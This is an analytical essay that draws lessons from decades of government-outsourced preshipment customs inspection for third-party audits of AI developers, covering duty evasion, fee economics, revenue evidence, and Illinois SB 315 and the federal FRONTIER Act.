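# Lessons from outsourced customs inspection for third-party AI auditing

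## How private companies came to value imports

In preshipment inspection (PSI), a government hires a private company to check imports before they leave the exporting country. The company examines the goods, judges whether the invoice price is believable, works out which tariff rate applies and reports to the government. From the 1960s dozens of developing countries bought this service, mostly from a handful of European firms. Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, counted 50 countries that had run a programme at some time by the end of 2000. The practice has since shrunk. Beverelli, Braml and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous Trade Effects of Pre-Shipment Inspections*, put the imports subject to it at $700 billion in 2010 and $87 billion in 2018. PSI has produced several decades of evidence on what happens when a government relies on commercial inspectors, which bears on current plans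 to have private auditors check the companies that build advanced AI.

### Import duty and the ways to evade it

An import duty is a tax on goods entering a country. Most tariffs are ad valorem, meaning that the duty is a percentage of the goods' value. The percentage depends on the goods' category in the official tariff schedule. Determining the value is called customs valuation. The World Bank's *Customs Modernization Handbook* (2005) points out that this step is vulnerable because the law fixes the rates, but the importer declares the value, which can differ from one transaction to the next.

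Undervaluation means declaring a price below the true one, usually to pay less duty. The importer can persuade the foreign supplier to write a low invoice, or forge one without the supplier knowing. Misclassification means declaring the true price but entering the goods under a tariff heading with a lower rate, for example by describing finished appliances as spare parts. *The Background, Requirements, and Future of the GATT/WTO Preshipment Inspection Agreement* (Rome, 1998) describes these methods, drawing on a 1995 World Bank study by Patrick Low.

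Over-invoicing is declaring a price above the true one. Importers usually do it to move money out of the country, even though they then owe more duty. Suppose a central bank rations foreign currency and releases it only to pay for imports. An importer buys goods worth $100,000, presents an invoice for $130,000 and gets permission to send that sum abroad. The supplier keeps $100,000 and puts the other $30,000 in the importer's foreign bank account. The importer might instead sell the spare currency on the black market at home, where it fetches a premium. Rome adds other motives, including dodging direct taxes and transferring illicit funds.

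Customs officers were supposed to catch all this, but many governments did not trust them to. By Yang's figures, import duties supplied an average of 23% of central government revenue across developing countries in 1990. Johnson, in *Committing to civil service reform*, observes that a developing country's customs service typically accounts for a large share of its revenue and an even larger share of its corruption. Officers can take bribes to pass false invoices they spot, and they can hold up honest shipments, claiming some discrepancy in the papers, until the importer pays. Rome reports that importers in Indonesia before 1985 often paid bribes estimated at two million rupiah per consignment to speed up inspections.

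Even an honest customs officer would have struggled to check prices, because most of the evidence about a price sits with the supplier in another country. The World Bank handbook describes customs services that could not easily confirm that an exporter existed, let alone compare the exporter's copy of an invoice with the importer's. Asking the exporting country's customs service for help seldom worked. When developing countries pressed for a routine exchange of export values in the early 2000s, industrial countries objected that their confidentiality laws forbade it and that the volume of requests would overwhelm them. An inspection company with staff in the exporting country could visit the supplier, so a government that hired one gained access to information as well as, it hoped, honest inspectors.

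### One shipment, from order to clearance

Take an importer who orders machinery with a true price of $100,000 and arranges for an invoice of $60,000. The importing country charges a 20% tariff. Contracts differed in detail, but Low's study gives a standard sequence of six steps, which Rome reproduces:

1. The importer completes the import paperwork, arranges payment through a commercial bank and notifies the inspection company's local office. Payment usually runs through a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the seller on receipt of specified documents.
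2. The local office makes a preliminary check that the transaction is eligible and sends an inspection order to its affiliate in the exporting country.
3. The affiliate contacts the exporter, asks for papers such as provisional invoices, price lists and details of freight and commissions, and arranges a time and place to see the machinery. It also checks the price and the tariff classification.
4. Once the inspection is satisfactory and the exporter has supplied the final invoice and proof of shipment, the affiliate issues a report of findings, the document in which the company states its assessment. Here the report would show a dutiable value of $100,000 against an invoice of $60,000.
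5. The local office gives the report to the importer and sends copies to the importer's bank and to the authorities concerned, such as customs and the central bank.
6. The importer pays the duty and presents the report, proof of payment and the import declaration to customs, which clears the goods.

The fourth step depends on whether the company thinks the price is too high or too low. If it thinks the price is too high, the exporter has to justify it or cut it. An exporter who does neither receives a "non-negotiable" report, and the importer's bank will not release payment on that. If the company thinks the price is too low, it leaves the invoice unchanged and writes a higher dutiable value on the report. The exporter therefore bears the cost of a finding in a capital-flight case, and the importer bears it in a duty case.

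Physical inspection doesn't show what the buyer paid, so price verification is a separate job, even when the same company does both. Physical inspection happens where the exporter makes or stores the goods, or at the port of departure. The inspector confirms that the goods match the model, quantity and quality stated in the shipping papers. Under many programmes, the inspector then puts a tamper-resistant seal on the container, because the exporter could otherwise swap the contents afterwards.

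Price verification is mostly desk work. The company compares the invoice with the prices of similar goods sold from the same country under similar conditions. *Preshipment Inspection Programs and Their Effects on U.S. Commerce* (Hamilton, Tuthill and colleagues, 1987), a study for the US International Trade Commission, describes the method used by SGS (Société Générale de Surveillance), the Geneva company that dominated the industry. SGS asked whether a price fell "within reasonable limits" of the export price generally prevailing in the supplying country. In practice, it identified a range of prices on a reference date and checked whether the invoice price fell inside it. The comparison is valid only if the goods match their description, so the verifier sometimes relies on the physical inspector. Inspecting the goods otherwise helps little, and the World Bank handbook calls it a frequent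 error to think that physical examination is essential to verifying value.

A count of machines is also easier to verify than a price. Anyone who doubts the count can open the container on arrival and count again. A price can't be checked this way, because the same machine may honestly sell for different sums to different buyers, and the company's opinion rests on comparisons that someone else could have chosen differently. The companies intervened most often over price. According to Hamilton and colleagues, all three firms that inspected US exports in 1986 questioned invoice prices more often than product quality.

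In nearly all programmes the company's work ended with the report, and customs officials still collected the duty. In the example, the treasury receives the extra money only if an officer charges 20% on $100,000 rather than on $60,000. The report gave an honest official grounds to challenge the invoice, and gave an honest importer evidence against an invented discrepancy. As Yang explains, a finance ministry could also compare the duty implied by the reports with the duty collected and investigate the gaps, though only if it chose to. Governments varied in how much weight they gave the company's figure. Peru at first required customs to assess duty from the inspection certificate, but from 2000 it treated the certificate as one indicator of risk among others.

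### What the fee bought

Yang says the service usually costs about 1% of the value of the goods inspected, with a minimum of around $250 per shipment. The table applies these terms to the true value of the $100,000 shipment and of a $5,000 shipment undervalued by the same proportion.

| | $100,000 shipment | $5,000 shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice value (40% too low) | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Duty due at 20% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
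| Duty on the false invoice | $12,000 | $600 |
| Duty evaded | $8,000 | $400 |
| Inspection fee | $1,000 | $250 |
| Fee as a share of true value | 1% | 5% |
| Share of such shipments that must be fraudulent for the fee to break even | 12.5% | 62.5% |

The last row matters because the company charges for every shipment, honest or not. On large shipments, one fraud of this size in every eight covers the cost of inspecting all eight, provided customs collects what the report shows to be due. On $5,000 shipments, five in eight would have to be fraudulent. (The sum leaves out deterrence. If importers stop cheating because they expect inspection, the programme earns revenue without the company ever reporting a fraud.)

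At a 1% rate, the $250 minimum fee applies to any shipment worth less than $25,000, and the smaller the shipment, the larger the fee is as a share of its value. This is a good reason to exempt small shipments, and most programmes did, with thresholds that Yang puts between $500 and $5,000. Peru's terms from 1999 were 0.5% with the same minimum, so the minimum applied to every inspected shipment worth less than $50,000. Peru exempted most goods worth less than $5,000. Contracts also commonly exempted some goods whatever their value, such as newspapers, personal effects, diplomatic goods, defence supplies and fresh produce.

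### From capital flight to customs work

SGS began by checking grain shipments. SGS's *Leadership and Innovation Since 1878* recounts that Henri Goldstuck, a young Latvian immigrant in the French port of Rouen, noticed that grain exporters were losing money because nobody represented them where the ships unloaded. Buyers paid for the grain that arrived, and some always went missing on the way. Goldstuck offered to check the quantity on arrival for a commission based on the shipment's value, and governments later paid for inspections on much the same basis.

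The company won its first government contract for preshipment inspection in 1965, from Zaire, then called the Congo. Rome writes that for roughly the next fifteen years, inspection companies concentrated almost entirely on capital flight. They looked for prices that were too high, and an importer without a clean report could not get the foreign currency to pay the supplier. Seven African countries adopted inspection in the 1970s, and several Latin American countries followed in the mid-1980s.

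By 1986, according to Hamilton and colleagues, 25 countries required inspection of their imports from the United States. Almost all still used inspection to police foreign exchange, usually under a contract with the central bank. Thirteen did not even ask for the inspection report when goods went through customs.

Hamilton and colleagues identify Indonesia's as the only programme of 1986 that authorized the inspection company to carry out customs valuation. The government had taken import inspection away from its customs department in 1985 and given it to SGS, largely because of corruption in the department and also to clear congested ports. Indonesia ended the arrangement in 1997, but by then many other governments had adopted the idea. In Yang's count, Guinea and Bolivia started programmes in 1986 and the Philippines in 1987. Thirteen countries had active programmes in 1990 and 34 in 1995,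 then between 35 and 39 each year until 2000. The total of 50 is higher because some countries had ended their programmes by then.

The purpose of the older contracts also changed. Developing countries were loosening their currency controls, and importers who could buy dollars freely had much less reason to overstate their invoices. They still had reason to understate them to reduce the duty they owed. Even in 2001, according to the World Bank handbook, import duties came to 11.8% of import value outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, against 1.1% inside it. The World Bank's *Increasing the effectiveness of preshipment inspection services* (2001) reports that every active contract in 1993 included at least a little capital-flight work. In June 1999, 26 of the 37 user countries had contracts for customs work alone, and another eight combined customs and foreign-exchange work.

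This change of purpose explains most of the disagreement in the literature about which programme came first. Rome names Zaire in 1965, and the Commonwealth's *Preshipment inspection*, a handbook chapter on the trade rules, also dates government use to the mid-1960s. Yang writes that SGS introduced the first programme in Indonesia in 1985. But Yang studies inspection as a way to raise duty collections, and Zaire's contract would not count under that definition. Yang also counts only 13 active programmes in 1990, although 25 countries used inspection in 1986, which makes sense only if Yang left out the pure foreign-exchange contracts.

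The World Bank handbook says companies began this work in the mid-1970s, for central banks, about a decade after SGS's 1965 contract. The later date may reflect when several African countries were using them. SGS's own history describes the 1965 contract as a service to customs authorities, which contradicts Rome's account of the early years. Rome's account is more plausible because the 1987 survey found foreign-exchange control still dominant two decades later, and a company history written in 2021 could easily describe the first contract in terms of what the business later became.

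Few firms ever shared this market. Three companies inspected US exports in 1986, and SGS held contracts or licences with 23 of the 25 countries concerned. Yang lists four major firms for the 1990s: SGS, Cotecna (also of Geneva), Bureau Veritas of Paris and Inchcape Testing Services of London, which later became Intertek. Rome and the Commonwealth chapter add a fifth, the American firm Inspectorate. SGS still led in November 1997, after other firms had entered. It worked for 28 of the 34 countries using inspection and was the only provider in 18 of them.

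Yang estimates that governments and importers together paid these firms roughly $500 million a year between 1990 and 2000. Yang calculated this by assuming that each programme covered 80% of a country's imports at a fee of 1%, rather than using the companies' accounts. The calculation gives an average of $547 million a year, which implies about $55 billion of inspected trade annually. Low estimates that inspection covered only about 2% of world trade, but the fees were more significant for the countries involved, averaging 1.3% of central government tax revenue.

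### AI audits and AI auditors

An AI audit is an outside party's assessment of an AI developer's systems or safety practices against stated criteria. The auditor may test a model directly, for instance to see whether it would help someone build a weapon, or may examine whether the developer follows its published safety procedures. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research mainly test models, generally by agreement with the developer. Accounting and certification firms are more used to examining procedures, and check a developer's management and controls against a standard. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models. Some policy proposals would add the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a government licence to certify AI developers against safety outcomes. Unlike most customs inspectors, commercial AI auditors are usually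 chosen and paid by the developer they assess, which affects nearly every comparison between the two.

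## Who chooses, pays and instructs the inspector

A finance ministry that hires an inspection company wants it to find false invoices, and can drop a company that misses them. An AI developer that hires its own auditor has less reason to want problems found. But some customs programmes let importers pay for the inspection or pick the inspector, and some proposed AI laws would let a government decide who may audit.

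The table compares two customs arrangements with two American schemes for AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law in July 2026 and requires yearly audits of large AI developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would also require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed verifier.

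| | Customs, government appoints the company | Customs, importer picks from a list | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is assessed? | Importer and exporter | Importer and exporter | Developer | Developer |
| Who selects the checker? | Government | Importer, from companies the government has approved | Developer | Developer, from verifiers the government has licensed |
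| Who pays? | Usually the government | Importer or government | Developer | Developer, though the bill has no rule on fees |
| Who receives the full report? | Government and importer | Government and importer | Developer | Government and developer, at the same time |
| Who can act on it? | Customs, by charging the right duty | Customs, by charging the right duty | State attorney general, by suing for a penalty | Attorney general, by suing; Commerce Secretary, by suspending a model in an emergency |

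### Customs contracts

Many governments appointed one company for the whole country. Indonesia appointed SGS, and Cantens, Raballand and Bilangna describe a single company valuing Cameroon's imports from 1987. Yang writes that the finance ministry usually started and supervised a programme, often because an international lender had recommended it. The importer had no say in who inspected the goods. According to the Commonwealth chapter, importers also had no recourse against the company if inspected goods turned out not to match the order, because the company's contract was with the government.

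Other governments divided the work among several companies. Bangladesh had four in 2007, when importers needed the companies' certificates for most goods (Mala, 2007, *NBR strengthens monitoring to detect PSI bypassing*). In *Customs Appeal 39 of 2010*, the Bangladeshi judge Maniruzzaman (2026) describes one company as licensed for "Block-B" under a 1999 government order, which suggests that each company had its own part of the trade. If so, the block determined which company inspected a shipment, and a company could not attract more importers by being lenient.

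Elsewhere, importers chose the company from a short approved list. According to *When Is Pre-Shipment Inspection Required?*, a US government guide for exporters archived in 2012, this was the arrangement "in most cases", and only sometimes did one firm have exclusive rights. Either the importer or the importing country's government paid. Yang reports that in the years up to 2000 the government paid in most programmes and importers paid in some.

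The guide's "most cases" is weaker evidence than it looks. Its list of 32 countries includes some that inspected only certain goods, such as Mexico and Kuwait, and Kuwait's certificates covered technical standards, not prices. The guide also doesn't show which arrangement any of the countries used. Even so, importers probably had a choice more often than suggested by the usual description of PSI as a service that governments hire.

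Choosing the inspector gives an importer more leverage than paying for the inspection does. In the example of the $100,000 machinery shipment, a certificate that accepts the false invoice saves the importer $8,000 in duty. If the government appoints the inspection company, an importer who pays the $1,000 fee can reward leniency only with a bribe. If the importer can choose among four companies, the one known for accepting low invoices gets the business, even when the government pays the fee.

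The risk of losing its licence, however, discourages a company from being lenient. Suppose leniency would bring a company an extra $1 million in profit each year, and its licence is worth $5 million in future profits. Leniency is then profitable unless the government has at least a one-in-five chance each year of finding out and cancelling the licence. (These figures are invented.) So a list of competing companies can work, but only if the government checks their certificates and is willing to punish the companies.

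There is little evidence that inspection companies competed for importers by being lenient. The most suggestive case is Bangladesh, which first tried inspection as a voluntary scheme for a limited range of goods. According to The Financial Express' *Pre-shipment inspection in Bangladesh*, there was little scope to monitor the companies, and serious allegations of undervaluation continued. The Commonwealth chapter mentions a country, probably Bangladesh, where importers who used the voluntary service could clear their goods without customs questioning the company's valuation. This would have attracted importers with false invoices if the inspector was likely to accept those invoices.

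Inspection later became compulsory in Bangladesh, and officials found companies certifying prices that were far too low. The Financial Express' *CCH imposes penalty worth Tk 36m on PSI company* (2007) reports that Cotecna was fined 36 million taka over 21 consignments of betel nuts. The Daily Star's *NBR fines PSI Cotecna for under invoicing luxury autos* reports that the company also certified Hummer vehicles at $18,500 each when the actual price was $35,215. Investigators got the real price from General Motors and also compared reports from other inspection companies. A separate Daily Star investigation found that the government had cancelled one company's licence and was looking into others.

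These cases show that inspection companies issued false certificates, but not that they did it to win customers. If each company had its own block, the importer of the Hummers could not have picked Cotecna for its leniency, so bribery or carelessness is a better explanation. The betel-nut case is more informative about payment, because Customs suspended the company's claim for certification fees on those goods. Customs could apparently do this because the company claimed its fees from the government. An AI developer that pays its auditor has no reason to withhold the fee when the audit is lenient.

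### What SB 315 requires

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of advanced AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the requirement a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. Those states ask large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), they don't require an audit. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 for developers that meet the law's size tests by then.

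The auditor has to decide whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

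The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model could be this dangerous, but the Act leaves the threshold to the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own plan. A similar customs law would let each importer write its own tariff schedule and then hire a firm to confirm that it had paid those rates.

The developer also picks the auditor. The Act creates no licence and no list of approved firms. It requires "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first. Accountants may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety specialists may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

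A shortage of auditors could make the early ones more independent, since a firm with few rivals can afford to lose a client. But an AI auditor might have only three or four developers as clients, so losing one would take away a large part of its revenue. A customs inspection company dealt with thousands of importers, and no single one mattered much to its income.

On money, the statute has three provisions:

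- The developer may not retain an auditor if either party has a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor for its services.
- The developer may not make payment, or the amount of payment, depend on the audit's results.

An auditor therefore can't own shares in the developer, or agree to be paid $2 million for a clean report and $1 million for a critical one. The developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, because Section 10 sets no minimum term for the appointment and doesn't limit the developer's reasons for ending it. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor has one if it sells the developer other services.

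In 1997 a World Trade Organization working party, whose advice the Commonwealth chapter reproduces, told governments to avoid fee structures that create conflicts of interest and said that companies should not inspect goods in which they or a related company might have a commercial interest. Governments that followed this advice still held the inspection contract themselves, so a company did not need to please the importer to keep its job. Illinois has adopted comparable financial rules but has not changed who holds the contract.

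The auditor is entitled to see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but they leave the auditor with less evidence to show anyone who later doubts the conclusion.

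### What Illinois gets to read

The auditor must produce a report that states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and explains the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

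The Act lets the developer itself make the redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

The Act should be clearer about whether state officials may see the unredacted report. One clause gives the agency and the attorney general access to the report on request, but "with redactions" on the same permitted grounds. This doesn't entitle them to the full text, though a request might help if the developer had cut more than the Act allows. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from the freedom of information law, so the Illinois General Assembly evidently expected that the state might sometimes hold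 one. For instance, a developer could volunteer a copy, or the attorney general might obtain one in a lawsuit. The audit provisions themselves don't require the developer to hand it over.

The inspection company sent its report directly to customs, so the importer had no chance to edit it. Under SB 315, the auditor's findings reach the state through the developer being assessed. This matters most when the developer and the auditor disagree, because the passage officials most need to read may also contain details that the developer can plausibly call a trade secret.

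Officials also have less power to act on what they read. According to the US exporters' guide, goods that arrived without inspection usually had to go to a nearby country to be inspected, or else incurred heavy penalties. SB 315, by contrast, does not stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad audit. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the audit rule applies. The penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who passes a developer that broke the rules faces none under the Act.

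Officials also need the skill to use an inspector's reports, as well as the power to act. Johnson concludes that preshipment inspection works best where the customs service already performs fairly well, because the reports make it cheaper to catch evaders. By analogy, Illinois officials will need staff who can understand a technical audit and notice what is missing from it.

### Licensed verifiers and "regulatory markets"

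Other proposals would have governments license private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls this idea "regulatory markets". According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and supervises the regulators, but leaves the detailed technical methods to them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for their business. Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", which Fathom, a non-profit, turned into model legislation.

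The private regulators in these schemes are independent verification organizations (IVOs). Unlike an Illinois auditor, an IVO has to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, so it would be expected to object to a weak framework even if the developer had followed it perfectly.

Six members of the House, three from each party, are sponsoring the **FRONTIER Act**. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026, and it was still there in September. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. One sponsor, Scott Peters, presents it as an alternative to different rules in every state (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Illinois could accept compliance with such a law in place of compliance with its own if the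 state's emergency management agency found the federal requirements at least substantially equivalent.

The bill would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit on almost the same terms as in Illinois, including the rules on financial interests and pay. The largest developers would also have to retain an IVO, which they would choose from among the licence holders. To get a licence, an IVO would submit its proposed methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and show that it was independent of the AI industry.

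The bill bans result-dependent fees for compliance auditors, but the section on IVOs has no such ban, which is odd because IVOs would make the more consequential judgment. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules, which could presumably ban such fees, and require IVOs to disclose their funding.

The bill's reporting rules are much stronger than SB 315's. An IVO would send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Both the Under Secretary and the US attorney general could see the unredacted report and supporting materials on request, though the developer could still redact the public version. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond to any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether it considered the response adequate.

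An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model. The government would have less power outside an emergency. The IVO section sets penalties for violations such as failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or misreporting to the government, but not for declining a recommended fix. The Under Secretary's regulations could still make some fixes compulsory.

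**Connecticut** enacted a pilot programme in spring 2026. The consumer protection department may approve up to five organizations to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and an outside institute must evaluate the results (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). According to AI Frontiers, developers would typically select and pay the verifier, and certification would help a company defend itself in court but not shield it completely. (The legislature's analysis places the pilot in Senate Bill 5, while Fathom cites House Bill 5222.) Virginia has only ordered a study of the model.

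California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have given developers protection from lawsuits over harm if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general. AI Frontiers includes it among the schemes in which developers would typically choose and pay their certifier.

Certification was optional under the Californian bill, and Hadfield describes the Connecticut programme similarly, with companies opting in for the benefits. Both resemble the voluntary scheme in Bangladesh, where the reward for using an inspector was less scrutiny from customs. An optional certificate that brings legal protection appeals to careful developers, but even more to developers that expect to be sued and know of a lenient certifier.

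### Should developers pay their own verifiers?

Supporters of licensed verifiers say that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules fixed in advance soon fall behind the technology. A specialist firm can hire people with the right skills and change its tests as models change. Charging the developer also puts the cost on the business that creates the risk, instead of on taxpayers. Fathom argues that competition will improve verifiers' methods, and that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice.

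The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified fell short of acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. An IVO with doubts would therefore have a good reason to put them in writing.

The objection in AI Frontiers is that a developer choosing among certifiers will tend to favour an easy one. Competition rewards firms for giving customers what they want, so a certifier chosen by the developer can gain business by finding less. Yang thought that hiring private monitors might make sense if competition gave them strong incentives for integrity. A government choosing among inspection companies can create such incentives by giving the next contract to the company that finds the most fraud.

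How well the threat of revocation offsets this depends on how often the government discovers bad assessments. Customs officials could ask General Motors what a Hummer cost, and with thousands of shipments a year, they had many chances to catch a dishonest company. An AI verifier would assess only a few developers, mostly for the risk of disasters that have not happened, so a lenient one could go undetected for years. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce or validate earlier findings, which could expose a poor verifier before any disaster. Unless the Under Secretary used that power regularly, the threat of revocation would be a weak deterrent.

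The bill also weakens the deterrent of lawsuits by making licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm from models they have assessed, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. There is a reasonable case for this, since few firms would accept the work if a single mistake could bring a claim for billions of dollars. But it means that a lenient IVO mainly risks losing its licence. AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would lose money if it misjudged the risk.

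### How close the customs comparison comes

The main difference is that most customs inspectors worked for a government that had reason to want the truth about someone else's invoices, while most AI auditors work for the company they assess. Any success of the standard customs programme, in which the government appointed the inspection company, is therefore weak evidence about audits under SB 315. It is better evidence about what would happen if a state hired the auditors itself. Illinois would not need new taxes to do that, because SB 315 already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act.

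Programmes in which importers chose from an approved list are the most similar to the FRONTIER Act. In both, the assessed party chooses its inspector or auditor, but the government controls who can enter that market and receives the full report. Programmes in which importers paid a company they had not chosen are less similar to the Act, because those importers could not switch to another company. SB 315 differs more from customs practice, because the developer chooses freely among qualified auditors and redacts the report before the state receives it.

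The failures of outsourced customs inspection are more likely than its successes to recur in AI auditing. A government-appointed inspector had a client with an interest in accurate reports, at least where corrupt officials weren't sharing in the fraud or taking bribes to award the contract. If inspection companies issued false certificates even then, an AI auditor whose client would prefer a clean report faces the same temptations and at least one more, to please that client.

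## What inspection did to duty collection and customs fraud

The best evidence that preshipment inspection worked comes from tax revenue. If a company exposes false invoices and customs acts on its reports, the government should collect more duty on the same trade. Yang studied 104 developing countries between 1980 and 2000 and found that duty collections rose by 15–30% in the first five years of a programme. Studies of single countries are less favourable, and suggest that inspection reduced fraud in some and increased it in others. Research in Madagascar suggests one reason. Customs officers there made least use of an outside company's valuations when the most tax was at stake.

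### Duty collections in 104 countries

Poorer countries and those with more corrupt bureaucracies were more likely to adopt inspection, so comparing countries with and without it would be misleading. Yang instead compared each country with itself before and after its programme began. Nineteen countries had figures for both periods, from Indonesia, which started in 1985, to Georgia, which started in 1999. The other 85 mainly helped to show the general trend in duty collections.

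The main equation is:

ln *D*ⱼₜ = α PSIⱼₜ + ζ *X*ⱼₜ + μⱼ + δₜ + γⱼ *t* + εⱼₜ

It explains the duty collected in country *j* in year *t*, using these terms:

- ln *D* is the natural logarithm of import duties. Using logarithms means that the equation measures proportional changes, so large and small countries are comparable.
- PSI equals 1 if an inspection programme was active for at least half the year, and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient, α, is the effect of inspection.
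- *X* stands for other influences that Yang could measure, mainly revenue from other taxes and, in some versions, the average tariff rate.
- μ captures permanent differences between countries, δ captures events that affected all countries in the same year, and γ*t* lets each country follow its own steady trend.
- ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

Suppose a country would be expected to collect $105 million in a given year, based on its own trend and conditions elsewhere. If it has an inspection programme and collects $126 million, the extra 20% is the equation's estimate of the effect of inspection.

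Yang also estimated separate effects for the first five years of a programme and for later years. The table shows three versions of these estimates, converted from logarithms into percentages.

| What the estimate allows for | Rise in duties, first five years | Rise in duties, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Other tax revenue | 22% | 54% |
| Other tax revenue and tariff rates, in a flexible form | 15% | 46% |
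| Other tax revenue and changes of leadership | 33% | 38% |

The timing supports the idea that inspection raised collections. Collections were roughly flat for the nine years before adoption and rose as soon as programmes began. They did not dip just before adoption, as they would have if governments had hired inspectors after an unusually bad year and collections had then recovered by themselves.

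### Did inspection cause the increase?

Governments that hired an inspection company may also have been making other reforms. A more competent government would probably collect more of every tax, so Yang checked revenue from taxes other than import duties. It rose by an estimated 0.1% in the first five years of a programme, but the margin of error is nearly 20% in either direction, so a noticeable rise can't be ruled out. Average tariff rates didn't change much, so governments probably didn't collect more duty just by charging higher rates.

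Reforms within the customs service are harder to rule out, because Yang had no data on them across countries. Yang therefore identified periods in which the national leader, the finance minister and the head of customs all stayed in office, assuming that policy is more stable when the same people are in charge. Indonesia had nine such periods between 1980 and 2000. When Yang measured the effect of inspection only within these periods, the estimate for the early years rose.

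This test can't separate the effect of inspection from that of other reforms made under the same leadership. Yang also found that countries were about four times as likely to adopt inspection in the year after a new finance minister took office. If a minister arrived in 1990 and spent 1991 hiring an inspection company, computerizing customs and dismissing corrupt officers, the test would credit inspection with the results of all three reforms. Successful officials may also keep their jobs for longer, which would bias the comparison towards periods when collections were already improving.

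Some countries had inspectors before Yang's starting dates. Yang dates the programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo to 1995, but the country had already hired SGS in 1965 to police foreign exchange. For such countries, the study may partly compare one kind of inspection with another.

Yang regards the larger effect in later years as speculative. Collections levelled off from the third to the seventh year of a programme and jumped in the eighth, at about the time other taxes began to rise. Governments might have learned to use the reports better, but a wider tax reform would produce the same pattern. The early increase is more convincing evidence, and inspection probably caused a good part of it, though we can't tell from a study of 19 countries how much came from reforms that governments introduced alongside inspection.

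### Whether the gain covered the fees

Yang compared the extra duty with the companies' fees, using the lowest of the early estimates, a 15% increase in duty. Before inspection, the 19 countries collected an average of $15.25 in duty on every $100 of imports, so a 15% increase adds $2.29. If the company inspects $90 of those imports and charges 1%, its fee is $0.90, and the extra duty is just over 2.5 times the fee.

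A programme would have to raise duty revenue by only 5.9% to break even. But the estimate Yang used has a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%, so although inspection probably paid for itself, the data don't exclude a loss. The calculation also depends on high tariffs. In a country where duties came to 5% of import value, the same 15% improvement would yield $0.75 per $100 of imports, less than the fee.

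Yang counted only fees and duties, so the ratio leaves out delays to importers and any trade that inspection discouraged. Import volumes showed no clear change in the first five years of the programmes Yang studied. But according to *Heterogeneous Trade Effects of Pre-Shipment Inspections*, inspection requirements reduced trade between countries, especially in manufactured goods that vary by brand and quality. Inspection increased trade in food, though, perhaps because buyers valued the information.

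### Looking for fraud in two sets of trade records

Revenue figures don't show how inspection raised collections, so Yang compared trade records from both sides of the border, a method economists have used since at least the 1960s. The exporting country's customs service records a shipment as an export, and the importing country's records it as an import. If importers understate values only on arrival, recorded imports will be lower than recorded exports. Yang called recorded imports divided by recorded exports the "import capture ratio".

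Suppose foreign countries record exports of $10 million in finished appliances, which carry a 30% duty, and $10 million in spare parts, which carry a 5% duty. The table shows what the importing country would record with honest declarations and with two kinds of fraud, ignoring freight costs.

| | Honest declarations | All values declared 20% too low | $3m of appliances declared as parts |
|---|---|---|---|
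| Recorded imports of appliances | $10m | $8m | $7m |
| Recorded imports of parts | $10m | $8m | $13m |
| Import capture ratio, all goods | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Import capture ratio, appliances | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Import capture ratio, parts | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Duty collected | $3.5m | $2.8m | $2.75m |

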